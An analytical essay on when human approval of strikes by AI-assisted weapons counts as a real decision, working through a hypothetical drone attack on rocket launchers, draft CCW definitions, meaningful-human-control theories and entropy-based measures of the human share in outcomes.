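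People necessarily do some of the work of identifying and selecting targets before launch, such as deciding what goes into the target profile. Sari concludes that neither task is ever wholly automated, even in an autonomous weapon.

The wording of a definition affects which weapons a rule would cover. If a weapon counts as autonomous only when it identifies, selects and engages targets by itself, a developer can avoid the label by giving a person any one of those tasks. Some delegations feared that the person would only nominally approve targets the machine had proposed. But if performing any one of the functions were enough, the definition could include homing missiles that many forces already use lawfully.

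Sari would return to "select and engage", with "select" understood broadly, and ask which tasks people performed and which they delegated. He argues that when people keep either identification or selection, they are in effect preselecting targets for the machine. This is right if an analyst studies a vehicle and concludes that it is a launcher. It is much less convincing if the analyst only confirms the software's conclusion, since the software may have picked out the vehicle without human help.

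His broad reading helps here because a machine that narrows a thousand possible targets to one has done much of the selecting, even if a person approves the result. Investigators can use this reading without waiting for states to agree on a definition.

### The characterisation of June 2026

The experts' text of 5 June 2026, as Sari quotes it, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weaponry and other technical components that work together as a unit and can identify, select and engage targets "without intervention by a human operating the system". Sari observes that the autonomous functions may therefore lie in the weapon, in the other components or in both. A drone and the ground software that picks its targets could together count as a lethal autonomous weapon system, even if neither would alone.

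Under the first sentence of sub-paragraph 1A, a system can still be an autonomous weapon even though a person designed or programmed it, or determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. A commander who chooses a category of targets therefore does not take the weapon outside the characterisation. The second sentence excludes a system if the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets".

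The boundary resembles the one between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons in US Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service says that the American categories depend mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. The same is true of sub-paragraph 1A. The characterisation covers a drone that a pilot tells to find any truck of a certain type, but not the same drone sent after one truck that the pilot has picked out.

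The line between "a set of potential targets" and a specific "group of targets" is less clear. Three trucks an officer has marked on a map are a specific group, while all trucks in a province are a set of potential targets. If the order is to attack the vehicles of one enemy battery, wherever they now are, those vehicles could count as either.

"Determines" is even harder to interpret. An earlier draft, from March 2026, excluded systems when personnel "chooses the specific target(s)". Neither verb makes clear what an approving officer has to contribute. On a formal reading, the officer determines the target by approving it, while a factual reading requires the officer to be the operative decision-maker. The formal reading is easier to apply, especially for officials who classify a weapon before anyone has used it. But the factual reading fits the purpose of the exclusion better, because under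 the formal one a developer could change a system's classification by adding a button that every operator always presses. Sari wants to keep the exclusion alongside his broad sense of "select", so his proposal moves the problem of nominal approval from "select" to "determines".

The characterisation went through further drafts after June. In July it became paragraph 25 of a draft report, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called it "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, lists the chair's further suggestions on that paragraph, dated August 31, and a revised draft dated September 3. In a transcript of talks preparing for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair reports that the group adopted its final report, including a characterisation,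 by consensus on September 4. Austria complained at those talks that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. The June wording may therefore differ from the final report's and is worth checking against it.

The characterisation has not become treaty law either. Türkiye described it as merely descriptive, according to a United Nations transcript. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the Review Conference agreed in November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but did not open treaty negotiations.

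### An invented attack on rocket launchers

Suppose an army wants to destroy the enemy's truck-mounted rocket launchers, and its commander authorises attacks on them anywhere in one district. Staff connect a program to video and satellite images of the district. The company that built the program trained it on pictures that its engineers had labelled as launchers or other vehicles.

The program finds 1,000 vehicles and gives each a score from 0 to 100 for how closely it resembles a launcher. The score is not a probability, so a score of 80 does not mean there is an 80% chance that the vehicle is a launcher. The program flags the 500 vehicles that score 70 or more. The company recommended this threshold, and the headquarters staff kept it.

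An officer spends 45 seconds on each of the 500 flagged vehicles, looking at a picture, a score and a position on a map, and approves 490. A weapons planner assigns a drone to each approved vehicle. The drone flies to that position without a radio link, compares its camera image with the picture in the file, finds the vehicle again by itself and dives on it.

| Choice | What it settled | Who made it |
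|---|---|---|
| Category | Forces may attack truck-mounted rocket launchers in the district | The commander |
| Data | Which pictures the program learned from, and which images it searched | The company's engineers chose the training pictures; headquarters staff chose the images to search |
| Threshold | A score of 70 is enough for a flag | The company recommended it; headquarters staff kept it |
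| Nomination | Which 500 of the 1,000 vehicles reached the officer | The program, using the threshold |
| Approval | Which 490 of the 500 flagged vehicles the drones would attack | Formally, the officer |
| Weapon | Which type of drone to send, and when | The weapons planner |
| Final recognition | Which vehicle at the place the drone hit | The drone's software |

People made most of these choices, but only the last three concerned a particular vehicle. These were made by the program that flagged it, the officer who approved it and the drone's software. The commander and the staff who kept the threshold never saw any of the 1,000 vehicles. The staff's choice about scores still had large effects, because a threshold of 80 would have spared every vehicle that scored between 70 and 79.

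In NATO's deliberate process, several steps would come between a program nominating a target and a commander approving it. Here the officer has to do quality control, validation and approval in 45 seconds, and all 500 reviews together took six and a quarter hours. Dynamic targeting also compresses the steps, so compressing them is not improper in itself. But an investigator cannot assume that somebody else checked the sources or considered whether a particular vehicle was a lawful target.

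The program ruled out 500 vehicles that the officer never saw, and the officer ruled out 10. Many of the 500 may have been ordinary cars that any analyst would have ignored, so these figures alone do not prove that the program contributed more judgement.

What the drone decides depends on what happens after the officer approves the attack. If the launcher is still there, the drone only has to recognise a target that somebody has already chosen. If the launcher has driven away and the drone hits a similar-looking lorry parked in its place, its software has picked a vehicle that the officer never approved. If its makers had also allowed it to search nearby roads for another launcher, it could attack any launcher it found there, and the officer's approval would no longer specify which one.

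On a formal reading of sub-paragraph 1A, the officer determined each of the 490 targets, so the arrangement is not an autonomous weapon. If the headquarters removed the approval step and sent drones to every flagged vehicle, in practice the list would grow by only ten vehicles, but the same program and drones could together count as an autonomous weapon.

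## Testing whether the person's approval was a decision

In the attack on the rocket launchers, no drone flew to a vehicle until the officer had approved it. Each strike therefore required the officer's approval, but a required act can involve no judgement, like turning a key in a lock. To tell whether the officer made a decision or only gave nominal approval, an investigator has to examine what the approval could stop, what the officer knew and was free to do, and whether different facts would have led the officer to refuse.

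### Constitutive and corrective involvement

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define a person's position by its causal role in a decision process. A decision process is whatever turns inputs such as video into an output such as a strike order.

- Involvement is constitutive, which is how they define being in the loop, if and only if no run of the process can "effectively generate a decision output" without the person's contribution.
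- Involvement is corrective, which is how they define being on the loop, if and only if every default run effectively generates an output, but in some possible run the person intervenes and prevents, modifies or overrides that output or the process itself. A default run is what happens when nobody outside the process steps in.

Under both definitions, the person also holds the position because of this causal fact. Baum and Laux compare constitutive involvement to a gate and corrective involvement to a switch. A rule that an officer must approve each strike is a gate, and a thirty-second window for a veto is a switch. Baum and Laux see a difference in kind between the two, although a well-known scale of automation levels puts them only one step apart.

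Inattention does not change a person's position in the process. If their sign-off is compulsory, the attack cannot proceed without it, "however routine" it becomes. A supervisor on the loop who watches an attack and lets it proceed makes no causal difference to it, although the watching still has value if the supervisor would have stopped a bad attack. If the supervisor does intervene, that particular outcome would not have happened without the intervention.

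The simplest check is to ask what would have happened if the person had left the desk. The answer can differ between choices within the same system. In one of Baum and Laux's examples, a car needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver may still be able to adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory involvement. In the launcher attack, the program needed the officer's approval to send a drone to each vehicle, but the officer could neither approve nor override its choice of which 500 vehicles to flag. Staff who review the day's strikes and raise the threshold for the next day have asynchronous involvement, which can affect only later strikes.

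This causal test is easy to pass. Even a technician who keeps the headquarters' servers running seems to make a necessary contribution, unless the process is defined to exclude the technician. Baum and Laux intend the categories to describe a person's position in the process, not how well the person uses it. They point out that a person who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop without overseeing anything. They find the same weakness in European data-protection law's rule against solely automated decisions.

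### What a person needs in order to decide

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2021) say that a person who merely presses a button lacks "cognitive clarity or awareness". Others have tried to say what that involves. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of experts concerned with military robots, lists five necessary conditions for a commander or operator. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four for AI in general: causal power, access to knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. Together, the overlapping lists cover information, time, competence, freedom to refuse and responsiveness to reasons.

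An approver needs some information that is independent of the machine's summary to check whether the summary is true, and not only whether it makes sense. ICRAC asks for "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", which few people who order artillery fire have ever had. Baum and Laux offer a more usable test, under which the person must have been able, in principle, to form the same judgement by independent means. A radiologist who examines the scan and the patient's history as well as the software's flags meets this test, but a surgeon who can see the edge of a tumour only through an AI overlay does not. An investigator can list everything the approving officer was able to open and find out where each item came from. In an exercise, trained officers can study the raw video without the software's label to see whether they reach the same view. If the approving officer's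 recorded reasons only repeat the software's description, the test probably wasn't met.

Long use of a system can also make a person's judgment less independent of it. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care doctor whose sense of which patients are in danger has come to follow the warning software's models, even when the doctor overrides an alert. An officer who has reviewed thousands of flagged vehicles may have learned from the program what a launcher looks like.

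The approver also needs enough time to consider the question. For ICRAC, this includes time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental harm is likely. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* requires that a supervisor on the loop have situational awareness, enough time and a working means of intervening. An approver in the loop can prevent an attack by doing nothing, but needs awareness and time just as much. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in a difficult situation. The driver has no real chance to act and becomes a scapegoat for bad design.

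Logs often record how long each review took. An investigator can compare that with the time trained analysts need to answer the same question from the same material without seeing a recommendation. Review times that hardly vary are a warning sign, because difficult cases ought to take longer than easy ones. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that people who decide in advance can deliberate for longer but know less about the situation in which the weapon will act. They recommend making moral decisions early where possible and keeping the ability to adjust them at the last minute.

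Competence requires understanding both the weapon and the place where it is used. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, holds that anyone who activates an autonomous weapon must know enough about the surroundings, and about how the weapon works in those circumstances, to ensure that it will operate as intended and lawfully. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists signs of failure from earlier writing, including poor training, ignorance of how the system reaches its results, and unjustified trust in its accuracy. The most direct check is to ask officers what the system's output means and when it tends to be wrong. In the launcher attack, an officer who mistook the score for a probability would have misunderstood the main figure on the screen.

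An officer may be formally free to reject any target, yet superiors may make rejection so difficult that nobody does it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of an illusion of control when organisations make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it. Lacking a real choice may also affect how people see their own role. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on drone oversight in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash.

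Past refusals are the best evidence of whether the person was free in practice to refuse. It matters whether the rejected targets stayed off the list or were sent to another officer an hour later, and whether anyone reprimanded the person who refused. Having to explain each rejection in writing, but not each approval, also suggests a problem. Exhaustion does too, because *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) includes the ability to stay attentive in self-control. An officer in the fourteenth hour of a shift may be fully entitled to refuse but no longer able to concentrate on the reasons for doing so.

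### Tracking and tracing

A person can have information, time, skill and authority and still approve everything without thinking. The remaining condition is that the approval must respond to reasons. The most influential account of this condition is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people have the control needed for responsibility if the mechanism behind their action meets two conditions. It must respond to reasons, so that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances they would recognise a strong reason against acting and hold back. It must also be their own, meaning they see that their choices affect the world and that others may judge them for those choices. A person with agoraphobia who cannot go outside to help a stranger recognises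 the reason to help but does not act on it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows what kind of method this is and has to answer for the result.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act. They turn the two requirements into necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

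Tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a true belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose viewers see Roger Federer win match point at Wimbledon and switch off the television. They do not realise that rain has stopped play and that the broadcaster is showing the previous year's final. Federer goes on to win this year too, so their belief is true, but they would have held it even if he had lost. In the same way, a system used in an attack must follow the facts, and it must also follow human reasons:

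1. If there were children at the target, the system would lead its user to believe that there were.
2. If there were no children, it would not lead the user to believe that there were.
3. If this gave the people concerned a different moral reason, such as a reason not to attack, the system would change its behaviour accordingly.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system based on probabilities can meet the standard without being perfect, and that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. The program that told wolves from dogs by the backgrounds of the pictures fails the standard, however many it labelled correctly.

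When a person approves each strike, the third step depends on that person. An investigator can test the whole chain by asking whether a given strike would have stopped if a bus full of children had been parked beside the launcher. It would have stopped only if the picture had shown the bus and the officer had noticed it and refused. Exercises that include obvious errors can show whether officers catch them. If officers approve a picture of a school bus because it scored 85, they are not responding to reasons. They may be inattentive, or they may lack what *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* calls fitting intentions, because they are unwilling to make the effort.

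Tracing concerns whether some person stands behind what the system does. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink. For a system to meet the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using it must:

- understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have; and
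- understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects.

The same person has to meet both requirements for tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take the moral decisions, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Each group meets only one requirement, which leaves a responsibility gap.

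The first requirement can be demanding. Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators have trained.

### Whose reasons count

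Tracking and tracing test whether people control a system, not whether a particular officer decided on a strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to belong to a designer, a legislator or a commander. An attack could therefore be under meaningful human control even if the officer who approved it was half asleep, as long as the system responded to the commander's reasons and the commander understood the system. The reasons also need not be good. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, still controls the attack even though it is unlawful.

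*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) adopts a distinction between proximal reasons, which bear closely on a single act, and distal reasons, such as plans, values and the duties of a role. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly but fail to follow its passenger's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. In another example, an AI secretary declines meetings for a research leader, each time for a good reason, but over a week it turns away mostly students, whom the leader has a duty to supervise. An officer's approvals could go wrong in the same way. Each of 490 strikes might look justified, even if together they destroyed most of the vehicles that a district needed to bring in food, because no single picture would show their combined effect.

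Baum and colleagues also discuss an objection by the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp. If a system should follow the reasons that really count, and not just whatever its user cares about, some of those reasons may apply to everyone. Everyone has a reason to spare a child, for example, so an attack that responded to that reason could have been under anyone's control. Baum and colleagues answer that a person's role makes certain reasons that person's own, as a supervisor has duties to particular students.

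This reply works well for military approvals if the role is clear. If the officer's job is to confirm that each vehicle is a launcher, the approval has to respond to evidence about the vehicle, and if the job also includes protecting people nearby, it has to respond to evidence about them too. Many forces may never have specified which of these jobs the person at the screen has. *Meaningful human control* (2021) notes that tracking and tracing are high-level requirements that still need to be translated into practical properties.

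### Three purposes of a human approval

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini approach the matter from the purposes that human control should serve. They give the person three roles:

- As a fail-safe actor, the person prevents a malfunction from leading to an attack on civilians or to excessive harm.
- As an accountability attractor, the person is involved in a way that makes it fair to hold someone criminally responsible if the attack breaks the law.
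- As a moral agency enactor, the person ensures that a moral agent, not an artefact, takes decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

They require all three, which helps expose arrangements that provide only one. An officer who signs for every strike may take the blame without being able to catch any errors. An engineer who stops a faulty drone is a useful fail-safe but may have had no say in whether anyone should die.

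Amoroso and Tamburrini do not think approval is normally enough. They adapt a five-level scale from Sharkey's *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). At level 1, a person deliberates about the target before starting any attack. At level 2, a person chooses from a list that a program provides. At level 3, the program selects the target and a person must approve it. At level 4, the person has only a limited time to veto, and at level 5 the program selects and attacks without human involvement. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require level 1 or 2 by default and permit less human control only where states have agreed on specific exceptions. One exception they propose would allow level 3 approval when people have already chosen the targets during planning and the operator only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. On their view, then, an approval can be brief if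 an earlier human decision supports it.

### The value of being able to hold fire

If machines came to obey the law of war better than soldiers do, accuracy would no longer be a reason to keep a person in the loop. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) argues that human choice would still be valuable. The law of war permits attacks on legitimate targets but does not require them, so soldiers can spare an enemy they could lawfully kill. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, did not shoot a half-dressed enemy soldier who ran past holding up his trousers, because he saw the man as a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist".

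Shany and Shereshevsky value a soldier's ability to choose not to attack a lawful target, whatever the reason. They don't base their argument on compassion, because soldiers also act out of anger and cruelty. Having the choice lets soldiers remain more than parts of a war machine, and lets the people they aim at hope to be spared. An autonomous weapon that attacks every lawful target removes that possibility, and could also make war more destructive by using all the force the law allows. They acknowledge that a dramatic reduction in suffering might outweigh the value of choice, and that a machine that imitated human restraint would weaken the part of their argument that relies on the law permitting such attacks without requiring them.

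Shany and Shereshevsky accept that soldiers often have little choice themselves, since they act under orders and peer pressure and may fire at coordinates that a distant headquarters has sent them. But they think a formal ability to choose is enough. Courts hold soldiers criminally responsible despite such pressures, and an officer who usually follows software can still reject its advice. Shany and Shereshevsky therefore conclude that their argument against autonomous weapons does not directly apply to decision-support systems, even if officers defer heavily to them. They leave aside whether the systems are accurate and whether people can verify their output.

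Shany and Shereshevsky would count even a refusal on a whim as a choice, which sets the standard too low for judging whether an approval was a decision. Orwell held his fire because he could see that the man was holding up his trousers. An officer who sees a score and a symbol on a map has the same formal right to refuse but can't see the kind of detail that moved Orwell. The officer could still refuse on a whim, but that gives the person targeted little hope of being spared.

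The comparison with soldiers does, however, rule out too high a standard. A gun crew that fires at coordinates has not investigated the target, but few people would conclude that no human chose it. Usually an observer saw the target and a commander considered it, so the crew can reasonably rely on their judgement. When software supplies the coordinates, there may be no such observer or commander. If an investigator hears that the officer "relied on others, as soldiers always do", they should therefore ask who those others were and whether any of them had considered this target.

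### Necessary conditions or a matter of degree

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* says that oversight is effective if and only if the person meets all four of its conditions. It adds that the required level of knowledge and causal power varies with the context, so the same conduct may be effective in one setting and not in another. It is sensible to give each condition a minimum that rises with what is at stake. The minimums are lower for confirming a strike on a ship far out at sea than for confirming one on a lorry in a market town.

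Once every condition is met to a minimum degree, some can compensate for others. Expertise can make up for limited time, for example, since an expert may recognise a launcher in five seconds when a novice needs a minute. But an extra hour can't make up for having only a score to look at, nor can excellent video make up for not being allowed to refuse.

Information, time, competence and freedom give a person the opportunity to decide, and responsiveness to reasons shows that the person used it. Someone who had the opportunity but ignored it gave only nominal approval. An officer who studies the video, sees civilians and wrongly concludes that the strike is worth the harm has still made a decision, though a poor one.

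A machine's freedom in carrying out an attack is also a matter of degree. Van Diggelen and colleagues want people to make all moral decisions and machines only to carry them out, but admit that the boundary is unclear. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made before launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship has slightly more freedom, and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has more still. Van Diggelen and colleagues leave it to experts to judge whether a machine has any freedom in interpreting its orders, which matters here because approval given beforehand can settle less when the machine has more freedom.

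### Where two fair judges could differ about the launchers

The officer in the launcher attack had 45 seconds to review each of 500 flagged vehicles, saw a picture, a score and a map position for each one, and approved 490. These facts can support different findings about whether the approvals were decisions.

| Condition | Reasons to find a decision | Reasons to find a nominal approval |
|---|---|---|
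| Causal position | No drone flew without the officer's approval | The officer could not recall a drone or see the 500 vehicles that the program ruled out |
| Independent information | The officer could examine a picture as well as a score | The program supplied everything on the screen |
| Time | 45 seconds may be enough to recognise a launcher in a clear picture | It is too short to check sources or find out who is nearby |
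| Competence | An officer who knows launchers well may need only a glance | An officer who misreads the score may trust weak matches |
| Freedom to refuse | The officer refused ten vehicles | The refusals mean little if staff sent those vehicles to someone else |
| Responsiveness to reasons | The ten pictures may have shown buses or drilling rigs | The ten may simply have had the lowest scores |

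More evidence would settle several of these points. For example, if the ten rejected vehicles had the lowest scores, the officer may only have applied the program's ranking with a slightly higher threshold.

Two fair judges could agree on all the evidence and still reach different conclusions if they disagree about what the approval was for. One might hold that the commander had already considered the risk to civilians and decided to destroy launchers in the district, and that the officer only had to confirm that each vehicle was a launcher. This judge could cite Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, which describes human control as a series of judgements by designers, commanders and operators, with operators in some ways having the least control. On this view, 45 seconds with a clear picture was enough for the officer to make a real decision, though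 only about whether the vehicle was a launcher.

The other judge might hold that whoever gives the last approval must consider whether to attack this vehicle, in this place, at this moment. The commander had never seen the vehicle and could not have known that a family was sheltering beside it. The officer had no means of finding out. This judge would conclude that the officer decided at most that the vehicle looked like a launcher, and that nobody decided that attacking it there and then was acceptable.

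The second judge has the stronger case wherever civilians might be near the target, because general planning for a district cannot show who is standing next to a particular lorry. In an empty desert, the first judge's view is more convincing. Orders, training material and job descriptions may show which question the force expected the officer to answer, but a force cannot turn a narrow check into a full decision by calling it one.

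Either judge should also assess the 490 approvals separately. The officer may have made a real decision after studying a sharp picture of a launcher in an open field, but later approved a blurred shape under trees because it scored 91.

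## Measuring how much the person changed the outcome

Even if an officer's approval was a real decision, it may have changed the outcome very little. Several measures quantify a person's contribution to an outcome, but they can give very different values for the same officer because each compares what happened with a different alternative.

### Whether the strike would have happened anyway

Under the but-for test, the traditional starting point, an act causes an event if the event would not have happened without the act. The officer's approvals in the launcher attack pass this test, since no drone flew without one. The program's flags pass it too, because the officer could approve only flagged vehicles.

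The but-for test gives only a yes or a no. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern extend it into a scale. They define an act's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote for the winner became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so N is zero and each of those voters has a degree of 1.

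In the launcher attack, N is zero for both the flag and the approval, so each has a degree of 1. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a similar case, in which a forest is so wet that it burns only if lightning strikes and an arsonist also drops a match. The degrees need not add up to 1 because they are not shares of a whole. Like Baum and Laux's test of causal position, the scale does not distinguish between an officer who studied the picture closely and one who pressed "approve" while talking to a colleague, since both have a degree of 1.

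The scale is more useful for finding out whether a refusal would have worked. Suppose that whenever the officer refuses a vehicle, staff send it to a second officer, who approves everything. The first officer's refusal alone could not have saved any vehicle. In the simplest model, it would have done so only if the second officer's habit had also changed, so the first officer's degree falls to 1/2. A more detailed model can give a different number. Halpern considers this an advantage, because people then have to argue about which model describes the events better.

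Chockler and Halpern account for what a person knows separately, through a "degree of blame". This is the person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they think possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but since none of them knows who has the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

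This definition favours blind trust if it is applied to an officer's actual beliefs. Suppose a drone destroys a lorry that was carrying pipes. An officer who thought there was a 10% chance that the vehicle was not a launcher has a degree of blame of 0.1, while an officer who trusted the program completely has a degree of zero. Chockler and Halpern point out that a court may look instead at what the person should have known, as with a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking the patient's blood pressure. That is a better standard for the officer too, but somebody has to decide what the officer should have checked, because the formula does not specify it.

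*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) presents a newer method for chains of decisions, using the example of a clinician and an AI assistant who treat a patient over time. The method divides the total effect of one action among the clinician's later actions, the assistant's later actions and the changes in the patient's condition. An investigator could in principle use it to trace how the staff's choice of a threshold of 70 led to particular strikes, but would need a model of how the officer would have responded to a different list, which few investigators will have.

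### The person's share of the uncertainty

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, the engineers Douer and Meyer (2018) measure a person's contribution across many cases, using an autonomous weapon as their example. They reason that if an observer could predict every strike from the program's output alone, the person added nothing. The harder the strikes are to predict from that output, the more the person contributed.

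They measure unpredictability by entropy, a quantity from information theory. If an event has several possible outcomes with probabilities p, its entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that an event with two outcomes can have. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. An event that happens 98% of the time has an entropy of only about 0.14 bits, because someone who always predicts it will seldom be wrong.

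Let Y stand for whether the program flagged a vehicle and X for whether the officer sent a drone to it. H(X) is the uncertainty about X for someone who knows nothing about the vehicle. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once that person learns whether the program flagged it. Douer and Meyer define the human share as

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

where H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the flag and the strike taken together. The share is 0 if the program's output fully determines the strikes, and 1 if the strikes are independent of that output.

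For the launcher attack, the calculation is short:

1. The officer sent drones to 490 of the 1,000 vehicles. A vehicle picked at random therefore had a 49% chance of being on the strike list, and H(X) is almost exactly 1 bit.
2. Nobody attacked an unflagged vehicle, so no uncertainty remains about those 500. The officer approved 98% of the flagged vehicles, which leaves 0.14 bits for each. The average over all 1,000 vehicles is 0.07 bits.
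3. Dividing 0.07 by 1 gives a human share of about 0.07.

If the officer had approved 70% of the flagged vehicles, the share would have been 0.44 / 0.93, or about 0.47. If the officer had tossed a coin for each vehicle, it would have been 0.50 / 0.81, or about 0.62. The formula gives a higher share to an officer who tosses coins than to one who refuses 30% of the vehicles after careful study.

This happens because the formula counts everything that the program's output does not explain as the person's contribution. Douer and Meyer assume that the combined system has no random noise, and in the weapon example they also assume a rational operator who knows how good the program is. Such an operator departs from the program only because of other information or different priorities. A real officer may also do so because of fatigue or a slip of the mouse, and the formula counts that as a contribution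 too.

The result also depends on which vehicles the investigator counts. If the calculation includes only the 500 flagged vehicles, knowing that the program flagged a vehicle does not reduce the uncertainty, since it flagged every one of them. H(X|Y) then equals H(X), and the share is 1 even though the officer approved 98%. If the program had searched 10,000 vehicles and flagged the same 500, and the calculation included all 10,000, the same approvals would have produced a share of about 0.025. Anyone who quotes such a figure should therefore state which vehicles it covers, because a military could make its officers look more influential by counting only flagged vehicles.

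The share also depends on how much of the program's output Y includes. In the general version of Douer and Meyer's formula, Y includes everything the program measured, calculated and recommended, which here would include the score from 0 to 100. If the officer refused only the ten lowest-scoring vehicles, an observer who knew the scores could predict every refusal, and the share would fall from 0.07 to 0, while the approval rate would stay at 98%.

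Douer and Meyer use the model to predict what share a rational operator would have. They measure how well the person and the program each tell targets from other objects with a number called sensitivity. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average target and the average non-target on whatever feature the observer uses. In their example, once the program is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share drops below 20%. The share is higher if the operator and the program weigh mistakes very differently, because the operator then has reason to overrule even a good program. The model is the same for a person in the loop and a person on the loop, as long as both have the same information and time to act. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

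### An experiment in which a larger share made results worse

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested these predictions on 60 students at Tel Aviv University. The students played factory inspectors. On each trial they saw a rectangle that stood for an item and had to judge whether the item was defective. The rectangles for defective items tended to be longer. A red or green signal showed a program's verdict on the same item. The students gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one. (The paper misprints the numerator of the formula as H(X,Y) − H(X).)

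The researchers set the students' sensitivity by changing how much the two groups of rectangles overlapped. Half of the students had a sensitivity of 1 and half had 2.3. Every student worked with both a weak program, which had a sensitivity of 1 and classified 69% of items correctly, and a strong one, which had a sensitivity of 2.3 and classified 87% correctly.

| Student's sensitivity | Program's sensitivity | Share predicted for a rational user | Share measured |
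|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except where weak students used the strong program. Those students' predicted contribution was 12%, but their measured contribution was 46%. When they combined their own judgement with the program's advice, their average sensitivity was 2.0, below the program's 2.3. They would have done better by following its advice every time. Douer and Meyer attribute this mainly to overconfidence. In a second experiment with 30 other students, the measured contribution for the same pairing was 43%.

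A large human share therefore doesn't prove that a decision was good, and requiring officers to overrule the program more often could lead to more wrong strikes. But the students had only one task, and the program was good at it. An officer may also have to consider whether civilians are near the vehicle, which a program that only recognises launchers cannot assess. The students also learned after every trial whether they had been right, while an officer may never find out.

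### What ten refusals can hide

Approval rates are easier to obtain than entropies, and they mislead in a similar way. Suppose 50 of the 500 flags in the launcher attack were wrong and the officer refused ten vehicles. If the officer had recognised ten of the errors, 40 wrong vehicles would remain among the 490 approved. If the officer had refused ten vehicles at random, about one would have been an error, leaving about 49 wrong vehicles among those approved. That is 10%, the same error rate as the list had before review. In both cases, the approval rate is 98%, and Douer and Meyer's formula gives 0.07 if Y is only the flag.

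The table compares five ways in which an officer might have dealt with the same 500 flags.

| What the officer does | Vehicles approved | Human share by the formula | Wrong flags caught, of 50 | Real launchers refused, of 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses ten at random | 490 | 0.07 | about 1 | about 9 |
| Refuses ten, all of them errors | 490 | 0.07 | 10 | 0 |
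| Examines each one well | 455 | 0.22 | 40 | 5 |
| Tosses a coin each time | about 250 | 0.62 | about 25 | about 225 |

The officer who examines each vehicle properly protects the most people but has a much smaller share than the one who tosses a coin. A high refusal rate is also a poor guide to the quality of oversight. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that frequent corrections do not necessarily mean good oversight and recommends combining such figures with reviews of individual cases.

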